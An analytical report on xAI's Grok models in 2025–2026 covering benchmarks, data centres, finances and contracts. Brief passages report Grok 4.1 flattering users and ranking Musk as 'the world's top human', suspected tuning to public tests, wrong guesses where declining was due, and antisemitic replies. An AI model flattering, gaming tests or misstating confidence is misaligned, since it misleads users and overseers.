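| Grok 4.6 | 12 August 2026 | 156.2 | Claude Fable 5, 162.5 | GPT-5.3 Codex, 5 February 2026 | 6.2 |

Epoch AI dates Grok 3 to April 2025, when xAI began selling it to other companies through the API. With that date, the gap would be 3.7 months.

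The scores are estimates, and small errors can change these gaps a lot. Grok 4's 90% range runs from 145.3 to 148.5. At the bottom of that range, it was about three months behind, but at the top, no rival matched it until GPT-5 came out 29 days later. The same calculation puts Grok 4.6 five to eight months behind. So even allowing for errors in Grok's own scores, Grok 4 was roughly level with the leaders and Grok 4.6 was behind them.

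Comparing Grok with Epoch AI's trend line gives similar results to comparing it with individual rivals. Grok 4 was a little under two months behind the trend, and Grok 4.6 was about seven months behind. Grok 4.6 scored six points below the leading model, which by the rough METR conversion means the leading model could handle tasks more than twice as long.

### Grok 3 and the 64 attempts

xAI launched Grok 3 with a first place on Chatbot Arena and a chart of its results on AIME 2025, a new mathematics exam. In the chart, Grok 3 beat o3-mini-high, the strongest setting of a small reasoning model from OpenAI.

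An OpenAI employee pointed out that the chart compared the two models' exam scores under different conditions. xAI had included Grok scores that used "consensus@64", in which a model answers each question 64 times and the most common answer counts. This usually raises the score, because wrong answers tend to differ from one another while the right one recurs. The chart showed only single-attempt scores for o3-mini-high. With one attempt per question, Grok 3 scored lower than o3-mini-high.

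Babuschkin, the xAI co-founder, replied that OpenAI had published similar charts, though those compared OpenAI's own models with each other. Giving a model 64 attempts is a reasonable method, and a customer willing to pay for 64 answers might want to know the result, but xAI should have given 64 attempts to both models or to neither.

Grok 3's ECI score was 3.6 points below o1's, OpenAI's best reasoning model at the time. The comparison is a little unfair to Grok 3, because the version sold through the API answered without reasoning at length first. OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which also answered without lengthy reasoning and came out ten days after Grok 3, scored 137.6 to Grok 3's 139.1. The error ranges overlap, but the result was impressive for a company not yet two years old, and the disputed chart rather distracted from it.

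### Grok 4 almost reaches the top

xAI reported that Grok 4 answered 26.9% of Humanity's Last Exam without tools such as web search. The best models from Google and OpenAI were then at about 21%. Scientific American gives the company's claimed score as 44.4%, which belongs to Grok 4 Heavy with tools switched on.

Grok 4's 15.9% on ARC-AGI-2 is stronger evidence because the foundation behind the test confirmed it. The score was nearly double the previous best from a commercial model, though Grok 4 still failed about five puzzles in six.

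On the ECI, Grok 4 finished 0.6 points behind o3-pro, effectively a tie, and another independent index briefly ranked it first. Musk's claim that it was the "smartest AI in the world" was therefore defensible on 9 July 2025, unlike most of his later forecasts.

Grok 4's claim to the lead stopped being defensible on 7 August, when OpenAI released GPT-5. If xAI had held Grok 4 back for 42 days, until its safety report was ready, the model would have come out 13 days after GPT-5 and three points behind it. Releasing early therefore affected the ranking in this one case, though a delay of one or two weeks would still have left Grok 4 some time near the top.

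### Falling behind, November 2025 to April 2026

Grok 4.1 took first place in LMArena's text ranking on 17 November 2025. Google's Gemini 3 Pro overtook it a day later.

Voters reward charm as well as ability, so an agreeable chatbot can win votes without being any better at mathematics. A Gizmodo reviewer found Grok 4.1 more "eager to please" than its predecessors, and around the time of its release users noticed that Grok had begun ranking Musk as "the world's top human".

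When Grok 4.20 appeared in February, it scored four points below OpenAI's best model. Grok 4.3 then scored lower than Grok 4.20, and lower than GPT-5 had eight months earlier. The drop from Grok 4.20 may not be real, because Epoch AI tested a beta and the two Groks' error ranges overlap. But Grok's score did not rise in the time it took the leading models to gain about two points.

Grok did better on GDPval-AA, which compares the documents and analyses that models produce for realistic office tasks. Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Grok 4.3 a rating of 1500, up from 1179 for Grok 4.20. xAI seems to have made the model better at practical work without improving it much on the broader range of tests in the ECI.

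### Whether Grok 4.5 was "Opus-class"

Musk introduced Grok 4.5 in July 2026 as "an Opus-class model, but faster, more token-efficient and lower cost". Axios noted that Opus had been Anthropic's top model family until Claude Fable 5 displaced it a month earlier. Musk was therefore claiming a place just below the top, and the fair comparison is with Opus 4.8, then six weeks old.

Artificial Analysis' *SpaceXAI’s Grok 4.5 scores 54 to place fourth* (2026) ranks Grok 4.5 behind Fable 5, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, with a score 16 points higher than Grok 4.3's. Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026) reports the scores nine days after the launch, when Opus 4.8 was at 56 and Grok 4.5 was at 54. By then, two new models had passed them both, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, which is from the Chinese company Moonshot.

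The ECI scores lend less support to Musk's claim. Grok 4.5 scored nearly four points below Opus 4.8, which scored 157.7, and a point below even Opus 4.6, from February.

The claim holds up best in coding. In its model card, xAI compared the two models on ten public coding tests, and Grok 4.5 won seven, one by a tenth of a point. Some of the figures come from outside testers. Mercor's *Grok 4.5 and GPT-5.6 land on APEX* ranked it second on a test of realistic software work, where it scored 51.2% and Opus 4.8 scored 47.3%, though the margin of error was six points. Grok 4.5 came only seventh on Mercor's test of agents doing professional work.

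Two results in the card suggest that part of Grok 4.5's coding strength came from its harness, the software that lets a model open files, run commands and see the results. On the first version of the DeepSWE test, each model used its own developer's harness, and Grok 4.5 beat Opus 4.8 by 62% to 56%. On the second version, every model used the same simple harness, and Grok lost by 53% to 59%. The test itself also changed, so the harness may not explain the whole swing.

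Musk was right about the price. xAI charged over 60% less for Grok 4.5 than Anthropic did for Opus 4.8, and Grok 4.5 also generated far less text to complete each task. On Artificial Analysis' coding tests, it cost $2.49 per task, compared with $5.07 for GPT-5.5 and $11.80 for Fable 5.

He also called Grok 4.5 "maximally truth-seeking" compared to its competitors, but the evidence is mixed. xAI's own test found unsupported claims in 0.98% of Grok 4.5's answers and 3.35% of Opus 4.8's. On difficult factual questions from Artificial Analysis, Grok 4.5 answered 52% correctly, up from 35% for Grok 4.3, but it was also much more likely to guess. When it should have declined to answer, it gave a wrong answer 54% of the time, up from 25% for Grok 4.3.

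"Opus-class" fairly described Grok 4.5 as a coding tool but was generous for the model as a whole. The label was soon outdated, because sixteen days later Anthropic released Opus 5, which scored almost eight points higher than Grok 4.5 on the ECI.

### Grok 4.6 on easier and harder tests

Grok 4.6 had the best launch of any Grok since July 2025. Artificial Analysis (2026) scored it 61, level with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and just behind Claude Fable 5 (62) and Claude Opus 5 (63). The price had not changed. Axios' *Musk and Zuck make AI comebacks* (2026) described Musk and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg as back in "AI's elite ranks", though portfolio manager John Belton told Axios he wouldn't say they had caught up with OpenAI or Anthropic.

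Later results fit Belton's view better. Grok 4.6 scored five points below GPT-5.6 Sol, its supposed equal, on the ECI. In early September, Artificial Analysis (2026) added harder tests to its index and ranked xAI as the fourth-best developer, after Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Artificial Analysis made bigger changes to the index in late October, and Grok 4.6 scored 31 on the new version, according to its *Grok 4.6*. The median for models in the same price range was 41, and the leader, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 58.

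Some of that fall is due to age, since the leaders in October, and presumably many of the models used to calculate the median, were newer than Grok 4.6. But the new tests also revealed a gap that the old ones had hidden. On version 2.1 of Terminal-Bench, which sets long tasks on a computer's command line, nearly all the leading models were close to full marks, and Grok 4.6 was in line with them at 88.4%. On version 4.0, xAI itself reported 20.3% for Grok 4.6, 37.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 57.9% for Claude Fable 5.1. xAI ran Grok 4.6 below its highest effort setting, which may have lowered its score by a few points.

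Another possible explanation for Grok's fall is that xAI had trained it to do well on the public tests. Partly to prevent such gaming, Artificial Analysis raised the share of its index that uses questions or answers kept from developers to 40% in September and 60% in October. Grok's fall is consistent with this explanation, but Grok 4.6 did about as well as Fable 5 on AA-Briefcase, a private test of long office projects that no developer could have seen, so harder questions are probably the better explanation.

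### Grok 4.7 and the position in December 2026

In August, Musk predicted that Grok 4.7 would "exceed all current models". When xAI released it on 21 September, the company's announcement showed it beating Claude Fable 5.1 on three of seven tests, clearly on legal work and electrical engineering and narrowly on DeepSWE. It lost the other four, including Terminal-Bench 4.0 by 20 points. Grok 4.7 was still good value, at $6 per million output tokens against $50 for Fable 5.1.

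The comparison left out GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's best model at the time, and used the older GPT-5.6 Sol instead. Deutscher noticed that Astra beat Grok 4.7 on the electrical engineering test, where Grok had one of its best results. Another of the seven tests, CursorBench, comes from Cursor, the coding company that SpaceX had bought.

Independent results for Grok 4.7 are few and not very good. Five weeks after its release, models from Anthropic and OpenAI held the top five places on Artificial Analysis' index, followed by Google's Gemini 4 Argon with 50 points. In one of the rankings of professional work published with Surge AI's *DAYJOB*, Grok 4.7 scored 12.2%, level with Kimi K3 and slightly below Mistral Large 4.

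By December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra led the field, and Grok 4.7 was still the newest Grok on general release. 凤凰网's *Grok 5，究竟能有多强？* (2026), a Chinese news article, reports that several versions of Grok 4.8 were in beta testing. When a user asked Musk on 10 November whether Grok 4.8 could beat Claude Opus 5.5, he said no and called Opus 5.5 a masterpiece. He thought Grok 5 should be able to beat it, perhaps in two or three months.

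Musk had made a similar claim in November 2025, when he promised that Grok 5 would be the smartest AI in the world on every measure. xAI planned to release it in the first quarter of 2026.

### Computing power and the size of the models

Computing power is the best-supported explanation for Grok's rise. Musk said xAI used ten times as much computing power to train Grok 3 as Grok 2, using the new Colossus data centre. Grok 3 scored 8.3 points more than the updated Grok 2 on the ECI, the largest step between any two Groks in the table. xAI must also have improved its methods and data in those months, so computing power can't explain all of the gain, but it is the only factor that xAI is known to have increased so much.

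A shortage of computing power does not explain why Grok later fell behind. By then, xAI had enough to rent a large part of it to Anthropic, a direct competitor, while training its own next models.

Model size, measured in parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), may explain part of the dip in spring 2026. 凤凰网 reports that Musk planned Grok 5 with six trillion parameters, twice as many as the base model of Grok 3 and Grok 4, which puts those two at about three trillion. Musk also disclosed that Grok 4.5 had 1.5 trillion and was three times as large as the model before it. Grok 4.3 would therefore have had about half a trillion, a sixth of Grok 4's size.

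Smaller models are cheaper and faster to run, but they usually know less. Grok 4.3's weak score on factual questions fits this pattern, as does the jump in that score when xAI tripled the model's size. But size can't be the main factor, because Grok 4.3 beat the much larger Grok 4 on the ECI.

### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks and the developer's software rewards successful attempts. xAI said it had increased this training for Grok 4 until it used about as much computing power as the first phase of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of text.

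If Grok 3 and Grok 4 had base models of the same size, the 7.8-point gap between them must have come from something else, most likely reinforcement learning. Part of the gap exists because Grok 4 reasons at length and Grok 3 doesn't. Grok 3 mini, a small reasoning model, scored 141.0, so the gain from one reasoning model to the next was closer to six points.

The evidence is weaker for later models because xAI changed several things at once. It gave Grok 4.7 harder tasks, longer reinforcement learning and a new, larger base model, and the score on Terminal-Bench 4.0 rose from 20.3% to 38.0%. Only xAI could separate the effect of the new training from that of the new base, by training the old base in the new way, and it has published no such comparison.

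xAI committed early to scaling up reinforcement learning, which could have put Grok 4 level with the leading models for a while. Rivals were also scaling it up in 2025 and 2026, which would have shrunk any advantage.

### Distillation from OpenAI's models

Musk testified in 2026 that xAI had "partly" distilled Grok from OpenAI's models, meaning it trained Grok on their outputs. His testimony is good evidence that this happened, because the admission was awkward for him. He had spent years attacking OpenAI, whose terms forbid customers to use its models' outputs to build competing models.

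The testimony doesn't establish how much distillation helped Grok. "Partly" could describe a few thousand example answers or a large share of the later training, and the testimony doesn't tie the practice to a particular version. Distillation is a quick way for a developer to catch up, because it can train on a stronger model's answers instead of working out how to produce them from scratch, but it is much less useful for overtaking that model.

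Grok's record fits that description fairly well. Its ECI score rose quickly and came within a point of OpenAI's best model in July 2025, but never passed it. A talented new company with many chips and no distilled data could have produced the same record, though. The scores are compatible with Musk's testimony, but they don't show how many points the copied answers added.

### Coding troubles and the rebuild

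Reports in early 2026 described xAI as struggling with coding and rebuilding its AI effort. Grok 4.3's low rating on the second version of GDPval-AA, a test of office work, supports the claim about coding, because agents that do office work need many of the same skills as coding agents, such as using tools and keeping track of a long task. Grok 4.3 was rated 1085, compared with 1600 for Opus 4.8 and 1493 for the slightly older GPT-5.5.

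All of xAI's other founders had left by the end of March, which may have slowed the work, though nobody has published evidence connecting any of the departures to a specific weakness in Grok. Grok's worst result came soon after, in April, but a model released then mostly reflects decisions made months earlier.

In December, Musk said a team had spent six to eight months on the rebuild, using C and C++ to rewrite from scratch the software that trains and runs xAI's models. Engineers who had worked on software for SpaceX's Starlink satellites and Starship rocket took part. He expects new models to benefit gradually.

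By that account, the rewrite began between about April and June 2026 and ended near the end of the year. It started too late to have caused the poor results of the spring. It probably contributed little to Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.6, which xAI released during the work, and it may have held them back if it occupied some of the company's best engineers. Any benefit should appear in Grok 4.8 or Grok 5.

### Cursor's data and staff

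Grok 4.5 was the first Grok that xAI developed with Cursor, whose coding tool records how programmers work with AI models. These records are useful for training because they show real requests and which of the model's suggestions people kept. xAI wrote in the model card that it had given Grok 4.5 "supplemental training" on anonymised Cursor data to improve its coding and its work as an agent.

Those are the areas where Grok improved most. Between Grok 4.3 and Grok 4.5, its GDPval-AA rating rose from 1085 to 1535, and it caught up with GPT-5.5 on Artificial Analysis' coding index. Its ECI gain was much smaller relative to the gap, which narrowed by less than a point. A model that learned mainly from programmers' daily work would improve in roughly this way.

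In the same release, xAI also tripled the model's size and trained it with reinforcement learning on hundreds of thousands of tasks, most of them in software engineering. Either change could have produced a similar pattern. Cursor's staff may have mattered as much as its data, since they had years of experience building the harness around a model. The two DeepSWE results suggest that the harness added several points.

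## Data centres, funding and valuation, 2023 to 2026

The computing power that improved Grok 3 and Grok 4 came mostly from Colossus, xAI's group of data centres in and around Memphis, Tennessee. The local chamber of commerce announced the project in June 2024. xAI moved its machines into the shell of an existing factory and had the first cluster of chips running 122 days after it began work, according to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a filing required before a company sells shares to the American public. xAI then expanded the cluster from 100,000 chips to about 200,000 in time for Grok 3.

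SpaceX compares the 122 days with an industry benchmark of about two years for a 100-megawatt data centre. The comparison slightly overstates xAI's speed, because the benchmark is for building on an empty site and xAI already had a building shell. The 122 days also cover only the time until the first cluster came online, and the whole site was not fully running until December 2024. The build was still very fast, and the first cluster of Colossus II, which has sites in Memphis and nearby Southaven, Mississippi, took only 91 days.

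Musk's other companies helped xAI get chips sooner, in a way few start-ups could. In December 2023, when Nvidia's best chips were scarce, Musk had Nvidia send X 12,000 of them that Tesla had ordered. Tesla got X's later orders in exchange.

On 30 December 2025 xAI bought a third building, which it said would bring the complex to nearly 2 gigawatts and eventually to at least a million chips. By June 2026 Colossus and Colossus II together provided about 1.0 gigawatt of computing power, roughly half the planned gigawatts.

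### Turbines before permits

Colossus needs more electricity than the local grid can supply at short notice. It was to receive up to 150 megawatts from the grid. In November 2025 xAI announced a 30-megawatt solar farm that would cover about a tenth of the site's estimated needs, which implies that the site needs about 300 megawatts. The grid could therefore probably power about half of the machines.

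xAI made up the difference with gas turbines, many of them mounted on trucks, and started them without air-pollution permits. In the spring of 2025 volunteers flew over the site with a thermal camera and found at least 33 generators giving off heat. Shelby County's health department granted xAI a permit in July 2025, about a year after the project began.

xAI's position was that the turbines were temporary and that temporary equipment could run for up to 364 days without a permit. The health department accepted this. Environmental lawyers and the NAACP, the civil rights organisation, replied that the exemption had never covered machines of that size, and that the people breathing the exhaust had not had the public hearing that a permit normally involves.

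The dispute continued at Colossus II, xAI's newer site. The NAACP and other groups sued xAI in April 2026, alleging that the site was breaking the federal Clean Air Act. In July Reuters counted 59 turbines there without federal air permits, though their potential emissions were far above the level that requires a permit. The turbines were near mostly Black neighbourhoods where lung disease was already unusually common. In its registration statement, SpaceX told investors that it relied "significantly" on gas turbines and that its growth depended partly on regulators continuing to allow them.

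xAI saved time by running the turbines before it had a permit. If it had waited for the permit in July 2025, it would have had to launch Grok 3 with perhaps half the chips, or months later. The early start may have provided half of the power up to a year sooner, a far longer time than the 42 days by which the Grok 4 model card was late.

What xAI gained from its haste with the turbines should not be counted as a gain from neglecting model safety. The turbines' effect on the air in Memphis and Southaven does not depend on whether xAI publishes safety reports, and xAI could have tested its models thoroughly while running every turbine. Both kinds of haste may come from the same habit of acting first and answering regulators later, but evidence that xAI benefited from rushing the turbines does not show whether it benefited from neglecting model safety.

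### The tenants

In 2026 xAI began renting large parts of Colossus to other AI companies, beginning with Anthropic in May.

| Tenant | Agreed | Monthly payment | Period | Chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, first terms | May 2026 | $1.25 billion | to May 2029 | about 325,000 |
| Anthropic, amended terms | by October 2026 | about $3.1 billion from December | into 2029 | not stated |
| Google | June 2026 | $920 million | October 2026 to June 2029 | about 110,000 |
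| Reflection AI | June 2026 | $150 million | July 2026 through 2029 | not stated |
| Unnamed customer | September 2026 | $1.11 billion | from 1 December 2026 | not stated |

*Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares the first terms of Anthropic's deal, from SpaceX's registration statement, with the amended terms, from Anthropic's own registration statement. The Next Web reports the details of the Google deal. Reflection, a start-up that makes open models, is a much smaller tenant. It uses newer chips in Colossus II, according to Axios' *Open-source AI gets more compute from SpaceX* (2026). *SpaceX landed its fourth billion-dollar AI customer* (The News International, 2026) reports the last deal, citing remarks by SpaceX's finance chief, Bret Johnsen, at a conference.

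Johnsen didn't name that customer. The headline presents it as new, but Anthropic was also expanding its contracts that autumn and expected its full capacity in December, so the last row may overlap with the second. Without the last row, the rents total about $4.2 billion a month. Anthropic alone is due to pay almost as much each month as xAI and X together earned in all of 2025.

The computing contracts could end in less than three years. Either side can end the Anthropic contracts on 90 days' notice once the fixed periods run out in January and March 2027, so the widely quoted total of $120.5 billion is a maximum. *Musk Says Google Wants More SpaceX Compute* (Kowalski, 2026) points out that Google can also leave on 90 days' notice from 2027, though Musk says Google wants more capacity. Bloomberg's *SpaceX Inks $30 Billion Computing Power Deal With Google* (2026) adds that Google could have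 ended the deal if SpaceX had failed to deliver the chips by 30 September.

The short notice was also convenient for SpaceX before the flotation, when staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American share sales, asked whether it had considered publishing the Anthropic contracts. SpaceX replied that it wasn't substantially dependent on them, because either side could end them and other customers would easily take the capacity. Musk had written a few days earlier that "the short term was our request, not Anthropic's". SpaceX's largest customer has since gone from 19.5% of its revenue in the second quarter to 34.5% in the third. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is SpaceX's biggest customer, bringing in a third of revenue*, cites a Bloomberg report that this customer is Anthropic.

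### Why a company with a chatbot rents out its chips

Anthropic's first contract covered more chips than xAI owned when it launched Grok 3, which suggests that xAI had built far more than Grok needed. Fortune (2026) describes the rented capacity as unused, and SpaceX told investors that it could honour the contracts and still have enough for its own models.

A competing explanation is that xAI's own teams had trouble using the original site, a Bloomberg finding reported in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026). The teams faced delays linking it with two other campuses more than ten miles away. Its network was ageing, and it mixed several generations of Nvidia chips, while the newer sites use one. These problems also cast some doubt on SpaceX's claim of a "coherent gigawatt-scale" cluster, meaning one whose chips can all work on the same model, since Colossus and Colossus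 II reach a gigawatt only when combined.

Bloomberg's account explains why xAI didn't train Grok at the old site, but is less convincing on why xAI didn't use the site to answer Grok's users. Training a large model requires thousands of chips to exchange results constantly, so slow links make it impractical. Answering questions doesn't require this, because each group of machines can run its own copy of the model. If customers had wanted more Grok than xAI could supply, the old site could have served them, however slow its links to Southaven were.

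The price alone may explain the rentals, though, so they don't show that few people wanted Grok. Anthropic's first contract was worth $15 billion a year, nearly five times the combined revenue of xAI and X in 2025, and even a company with a moderately busy chatbot might take that money. But the rentals do show that xAI expected to earn less by using the chips for Grok than by renting them to a rival, which is a fairly damning estimate of what extra capacity would have brought in.

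Google, by contrast, called its contract "bridge capacity" to meet surging business demand for its Gemini models, according to The Next Web.

Grok's user figures are better than one would expect from the rentals. SpaceX counted 117 million monthly users of Grok's features, on X or separately, in March 2026, up about 31% from 89 million in December, in the quarter of the image scandal. But the count includes anyone who presses a Grok button under a post on X, and such users cost money to serve without necessarily paying any.

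Few users of X and Grok seem to pay. The newsletter theinnovationattorney found 6.3 million paid subscribers among 550 million monthly users of the two services in SpaceX's filing, or 1.1%, and compared this with Spotify's 45%. The comparison is unfair because most of those users came for a social network. The share would be at most about 5% if only Grok's users were counted. As the newsletter points out, SpaceX published no separate figure for Grok subscriptions, no revenue from selling the models to other companies, and no measure of how busy the data centres were.

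None of this shows whether Grok's safety record kept customers away. By spring 2026 Grok was also well behind the leading models, which would have been reason enough for a business to choose another.

### Revenue and losses

The registration statement gave the public its first detailed look at xAI's accounts. SpaceX reports xAI as its AI segment, which includes X for every period. In its October 2026 results, SpaceX called the segment "Super Intelligence".

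| Period | Revenue | Operating result | Capital spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $3.2 billion | loss of $6.4 billion | $12.7 billion |
| First quarter of 2026 | $0.8 billion | loss of $2.5 billion | $7.7 billion |
| Second quarter of 2026 | $2.6 billion | – | $15.8 billion |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $7.6 billion | first profit | $16.4 billion |

In 2025 xAI and X together lost about two dollars for every dollar of revenue. That revenue includes X's advertising, so Grok brought in less than the total, but outsiders can't calculate how much less.

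The segment's revenue was $813 million in the third quarter of 2025, just after Grok 4 launched, and $818 million in the first quarter of 2026. It hardly grew even though, in those months, Grok 4 was briefly near the top of the rankings, xAI released two more models, and Grok's user numbers rose quickly. Falling advertising on X could have hidden some growth at Grok, but Grok 4's near-lead can't have brought in much money.

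Revenue rose sharply once Anthropic started paying. Third-quarter figures in EconoTimes' *SpaceX AI Segment Posts $7.56 Billion in Revenue, $16.44 Billion in Capex* (2026) put a rough upper limit on Grok's share. If the largest customer is Anthropic, it paid about $5 billion of the segment's $7.56 billion. Reflection's contract added $450 million and advertising $538 million, which leaves roughly $1.5 billion for everything else, including Grok, X subscriptions, any smaller tenants, and six weeks of sales at Cursor, which SpaceX had just bought. Grok therefore brought in at most a fifth of the total and probably much less.

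Gerut (2026), in *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*, reports that SpaceX as a whole had revenue of $14.6 billion, an operating profit of $2.79 billion and net income of $4.4 billion for the quarter. The AI segment brought in $7.56 billion, more than the $5.25 billion from the satellite internet service Starlink.

SpaceX spent about $40 billion on the AI segment's buildings and equipment in the first nine months of 2026, more than three times as much as in all of 2025. *SpaceX Q3 2026* (Boucher, 2026) quotes Johnsen's forecast that the whole company's capital spending would roughly double in the fourth quarter, to between $35 billion and $40 billion. Gerut cites analysts who expect SpaceX's debt to rise from $50.7 billion in 2025 to $350 billion in 2029. If Anthropic and Google left in 2027, SpaceX would still have to pay for the chips.

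### Funding and valuation

Before the flotation, xAI's value rose from $24 billion to $250 billion in 21 months. Deals between Musk's companies set two of the valuations during that period. A post-money valuation is a company's value in a funding round, including the money just raised.

| Date | Event | Value | Who set the price |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | $6 billion round | $24 billion, post-money | Outside investors |
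| December 2024 | $6 billion round | about $50 billion | Outside investors |
| 28 March 2025 | Merger with X | $80 billion for xAI, $33 billion for X | **Musk's own companies** |
| About 1 July 2025 | $10 billion, half of it debt | none announced | Outside lenders and investors, and SpaceX |
| 8 and 9 July 2025 | The Hitler replies, then Grok 4 without a safety report | – | – |
| 6 January 2026 | $20 billion round | about $230 billion in press reports | Mostly outside investors |
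| 2 February 2026 | Merger with SpaceX | $250 billion for xAI, $1 trillion for SpaceX | **Musk's own companies** |
| 12 June 2026 | SpaceX's flotation | $1.77 trillion for all of SpaceX | Public investors |

Musk controlled both sides of both mergers, and SpaceX accounts for them as transactions "between entities under common control". In an ordinary takeover the buyer wants a low price and the seller a high one, so the price they agree on is some evidence of what the company is worth. Here the price mainly determined how the combined company was divided between the two sets of shareholders. Valuing xAI at $250 billion and SpaceX at $1 trillion gave xAI's owners a fifth of the whole. A lower valuation of xAI would have left more for investors who held only SpaceX shares.

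The $250 billion valuation had some basis, since outside investors had reportedly invested at a valuation only 8% lower four weeks earlier. But both valuations were more than 70 times xAI's 2025 revenue, including X's.

The rise from $80 billion to $230 billion also overstates the growth in xAI's value, because the first figure excludes X and the second includes it. The two companies together were valued at $113 billion in March 2025, so their combined value roughly doubled in a little over nine months. Part of that increase was newly raised cash.

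The dates limit what the table can show about the July incidents. Investors and lenders agreed to the $10 billion before the Hitler replies, so they couldn't have taken those into account. On 12 July, the day of xAI's apology, the press reported that SpaceX would supply $2 billion of the equity, but an investment by another Musk company is poor evidence of what outsiders thought.

The January 2026 round therefore provides the first outside valuation of xAI after July 2025. The investors included Fidelity, the Qatar Investment Authority, Nvidia and Cisco, and Tesla later disclosed that it had put in $2 billion. xAI raised $5 billion more than it had sought. The Hitler replies and the late model card clearly did not stop serious investors from paying twice the earlier price. They may have been willing to pay more for a company with a cleaner record, but nobody can observe that price. The round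 is even weaker evidence about the effect of the image scandal, which was only a week old when xAI announced the funding, because investors had probably settled the terms weeks before.

SpaceX went public after all of this, having filed publicly on 20 May. It sold shares at $135 each in the largest stock-market launch in history. By then nobody was valuing xAI separately, but SpaceX presented itself to investors largely as an AI business. Via Satellite's *SpaceX's IPO Filing Gives First Look Into Company's Financials* (2026) reports that SpaceX estimated the possible market for its AI products at $26.5 trillion, compared with $370 billion for space. Those are estimates of what every company in the world might one day sell, so they are a poor guide to what SpaceX will earn.

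Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX's IPO filing* argues that the AI value lies in the data centres. It reasons that if Grok were what protected SpaceX from competition, SpaceX would not rent the servers that train it to a rival such as Anthropic. This slightly overstates the case, because SpaceX could have both a valuable model and spare machines, but later accounts support Morningstar. Fortune estimated in July that the Anthropic and Google contracts could bring in about $26 billion a year, more than SpaceX earned in 2025, and suggested that this might help to justify SpaceX's price.

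SpaceX's shares soon fell below their flotation price, closing 7% under it at $125.33 on 4 August and dropping further that evening, according to Axios' *SpaceX tops revenue expectations in first earnings report after IPO* (2026). By 20 October they were back to around $146, judging by Gerut's estimate of what it would cost Musk to give one share to every American child.

### The Cursor purchase

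In April 2026, SpaceX agreed to supply computing power to Anysphere, the San Francisco company behind Cursor, and to work with it on models. The agreement also gave SpaceX the option to buy Anysphere for $60 billion in shares. If SpaceX declined, it would owe $10 billion, made up of a $1.5 billion termination fee and $8.5 billion for services. SpaceX exercised the option on 16 June, four days after the flotation, and completed the purchase on 14 August.

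SpaceX had agreed to pay $10 billion if it did not buy Cursor, which gave it a reason to exercise the option. Buying Cursor would cost $50 billion more than walking away, and SpaceX could pay that in newly issued shares. At the flotation price, $60 billion was about 3.4% of SpaceX, so its high share price gave it a cheap way to buy something it lacked.

SpaceX paid nearly a quarter as much for Cursor as it had for xAI and X combined six months earlier. In its filing, SpaceX said it was attracted by Cursor's records of how programmers work, which could improve Grok, and by a product that programmers already used every day, which xAI had not managed to build.

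Cursor also sells access to other developers' models. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it would stop supplying its models to Cursor, citing broken contracts at Musk's companies. It could also point to Musk's admission about distillation. OpenAI lifted the restriction on 2 December. For a few months, xAI's conduct towards a competitor threatened part of a $60 billion purchase, whereas no supplier is known to have cut xAI off over safety.

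### Government business

The Pentagon announced xAI's award on 14 July 2025, six days after Grok's Hitler replies. The military may order up to $200 million of work over the life of the contract, and Anthropic, Google and OpenAI received awards of the same size. The amount is small compared with xAI's losses that year, but the award gave the company a place among the Pentagon's main AI suppliers. Officials had almost certainly chosen the winners before 8 July, so the timing shows only that they saw no reason to stop the award after the replies. Senator Elizabeth Warren questioned the award in September, citing the antisemitic replies.

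On the civilian side, the government briefly dropped Grok. The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates purchases for federal agencies, had been preparing to offer Grok alongside rival chatbots. In August 2025 Wired reported that officials had withdrawn Grok from the plan after its replies about Hitler. Later that month the magazine reported that the White House had told the agency to put it back as soon as possible. On 25 September the GSA announced an agreement allowing any federal agency to use Grok for 42 cents over 18 months.

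OpenAI and Anthropic had reached similar agreements, at a dollar per agency, in early August, so xAI lost about seven weeks. This is the clearest known case of Grok's behaviour losing the company a customer, though political support reversed the loss. The delay cost xAI almost no revenue, because it charged only 42 cents an agency and the purpose of the deal was to get civil servants used to the product. Grok's replies caused the interruption, and there is no sign that anyone at the GSA had asked for a safety report.

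The US military expanded its use of Grok in 2026. On 12 January, while Indonesia and Malaysia were blocking the chatbot over the sexualised images, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that it would operate on the Pentagon's unclassified and classified networks. The following month xAI reportedly agreed to let the armed forces use Grok in classified systems for any lawful purpose.

Hegseth also spoke more plainly about restrictions than any other buyer, saying that the Pentagon would not use AI models "that won't allow you to fight wars". A supplier that accepts any lawful use has an advantage with such a customer. But this advantage concerns who may use the model and for what. The Pentagon can want a chatbot that helps to plan an air strike but refuses to help a stranger make nerve gas, and it would have good reason to want test results for both.

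### What investors heard about safety

SpaceX warned investors in its registration statement's summary of the main risks that AI products and X face changing laws in many countries, which could lead to penalties, forced changes to the products, fewer users or the loss of customers. Elsewhere in the statement, it said that the novelty of its AI products may attract more lawsuits and investigations, and that merely opening one could hurt the share price. It also listed the risks of invented facts, errors by AI agents, and prompt injection, in which hidden text hijacks a model.

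Companies write such passages to protect themselves from shareholder lawsuits and tend to list everything that could go wrong, so the passages are a weak guide to what worried SpaceX's managers. They do mean that buyers of the shares can't complain that they weren't warned of the danger.

The buyers seem to have had other concerns. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), capital spending was the figure that moved the shares in August, when SpaceX revealed that it had spent $18.37 billion in a quarter, about $5 billion more than analysts had expected. In October the analysts in Gerut's report were watching revenue, Starlink subscriptions, spending and debt. Musk's pitch was also financial. He argued that lenders had almost stopped financing companies that depend on AI data centres alone, and that SpaceX was safer because it also had rockets and Starlink.

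Private investors rarely publish their reasons for investing, and some may have asked xAI about safety confidentially. Those who did apparently found the answers acceptable or decided that the returns justified investing anyway.

The tenants had less reason than anyone to ask about Grok's safety. Anthropic runs its own models on the rented machines and keeps the rights to its models and data, so Grok's refusals don't affect it. Even a company that would never let Grok answer its customers' questions can rent the chips. By the autumn of 2026, chip rental brought in most of the AI segment's revenue.
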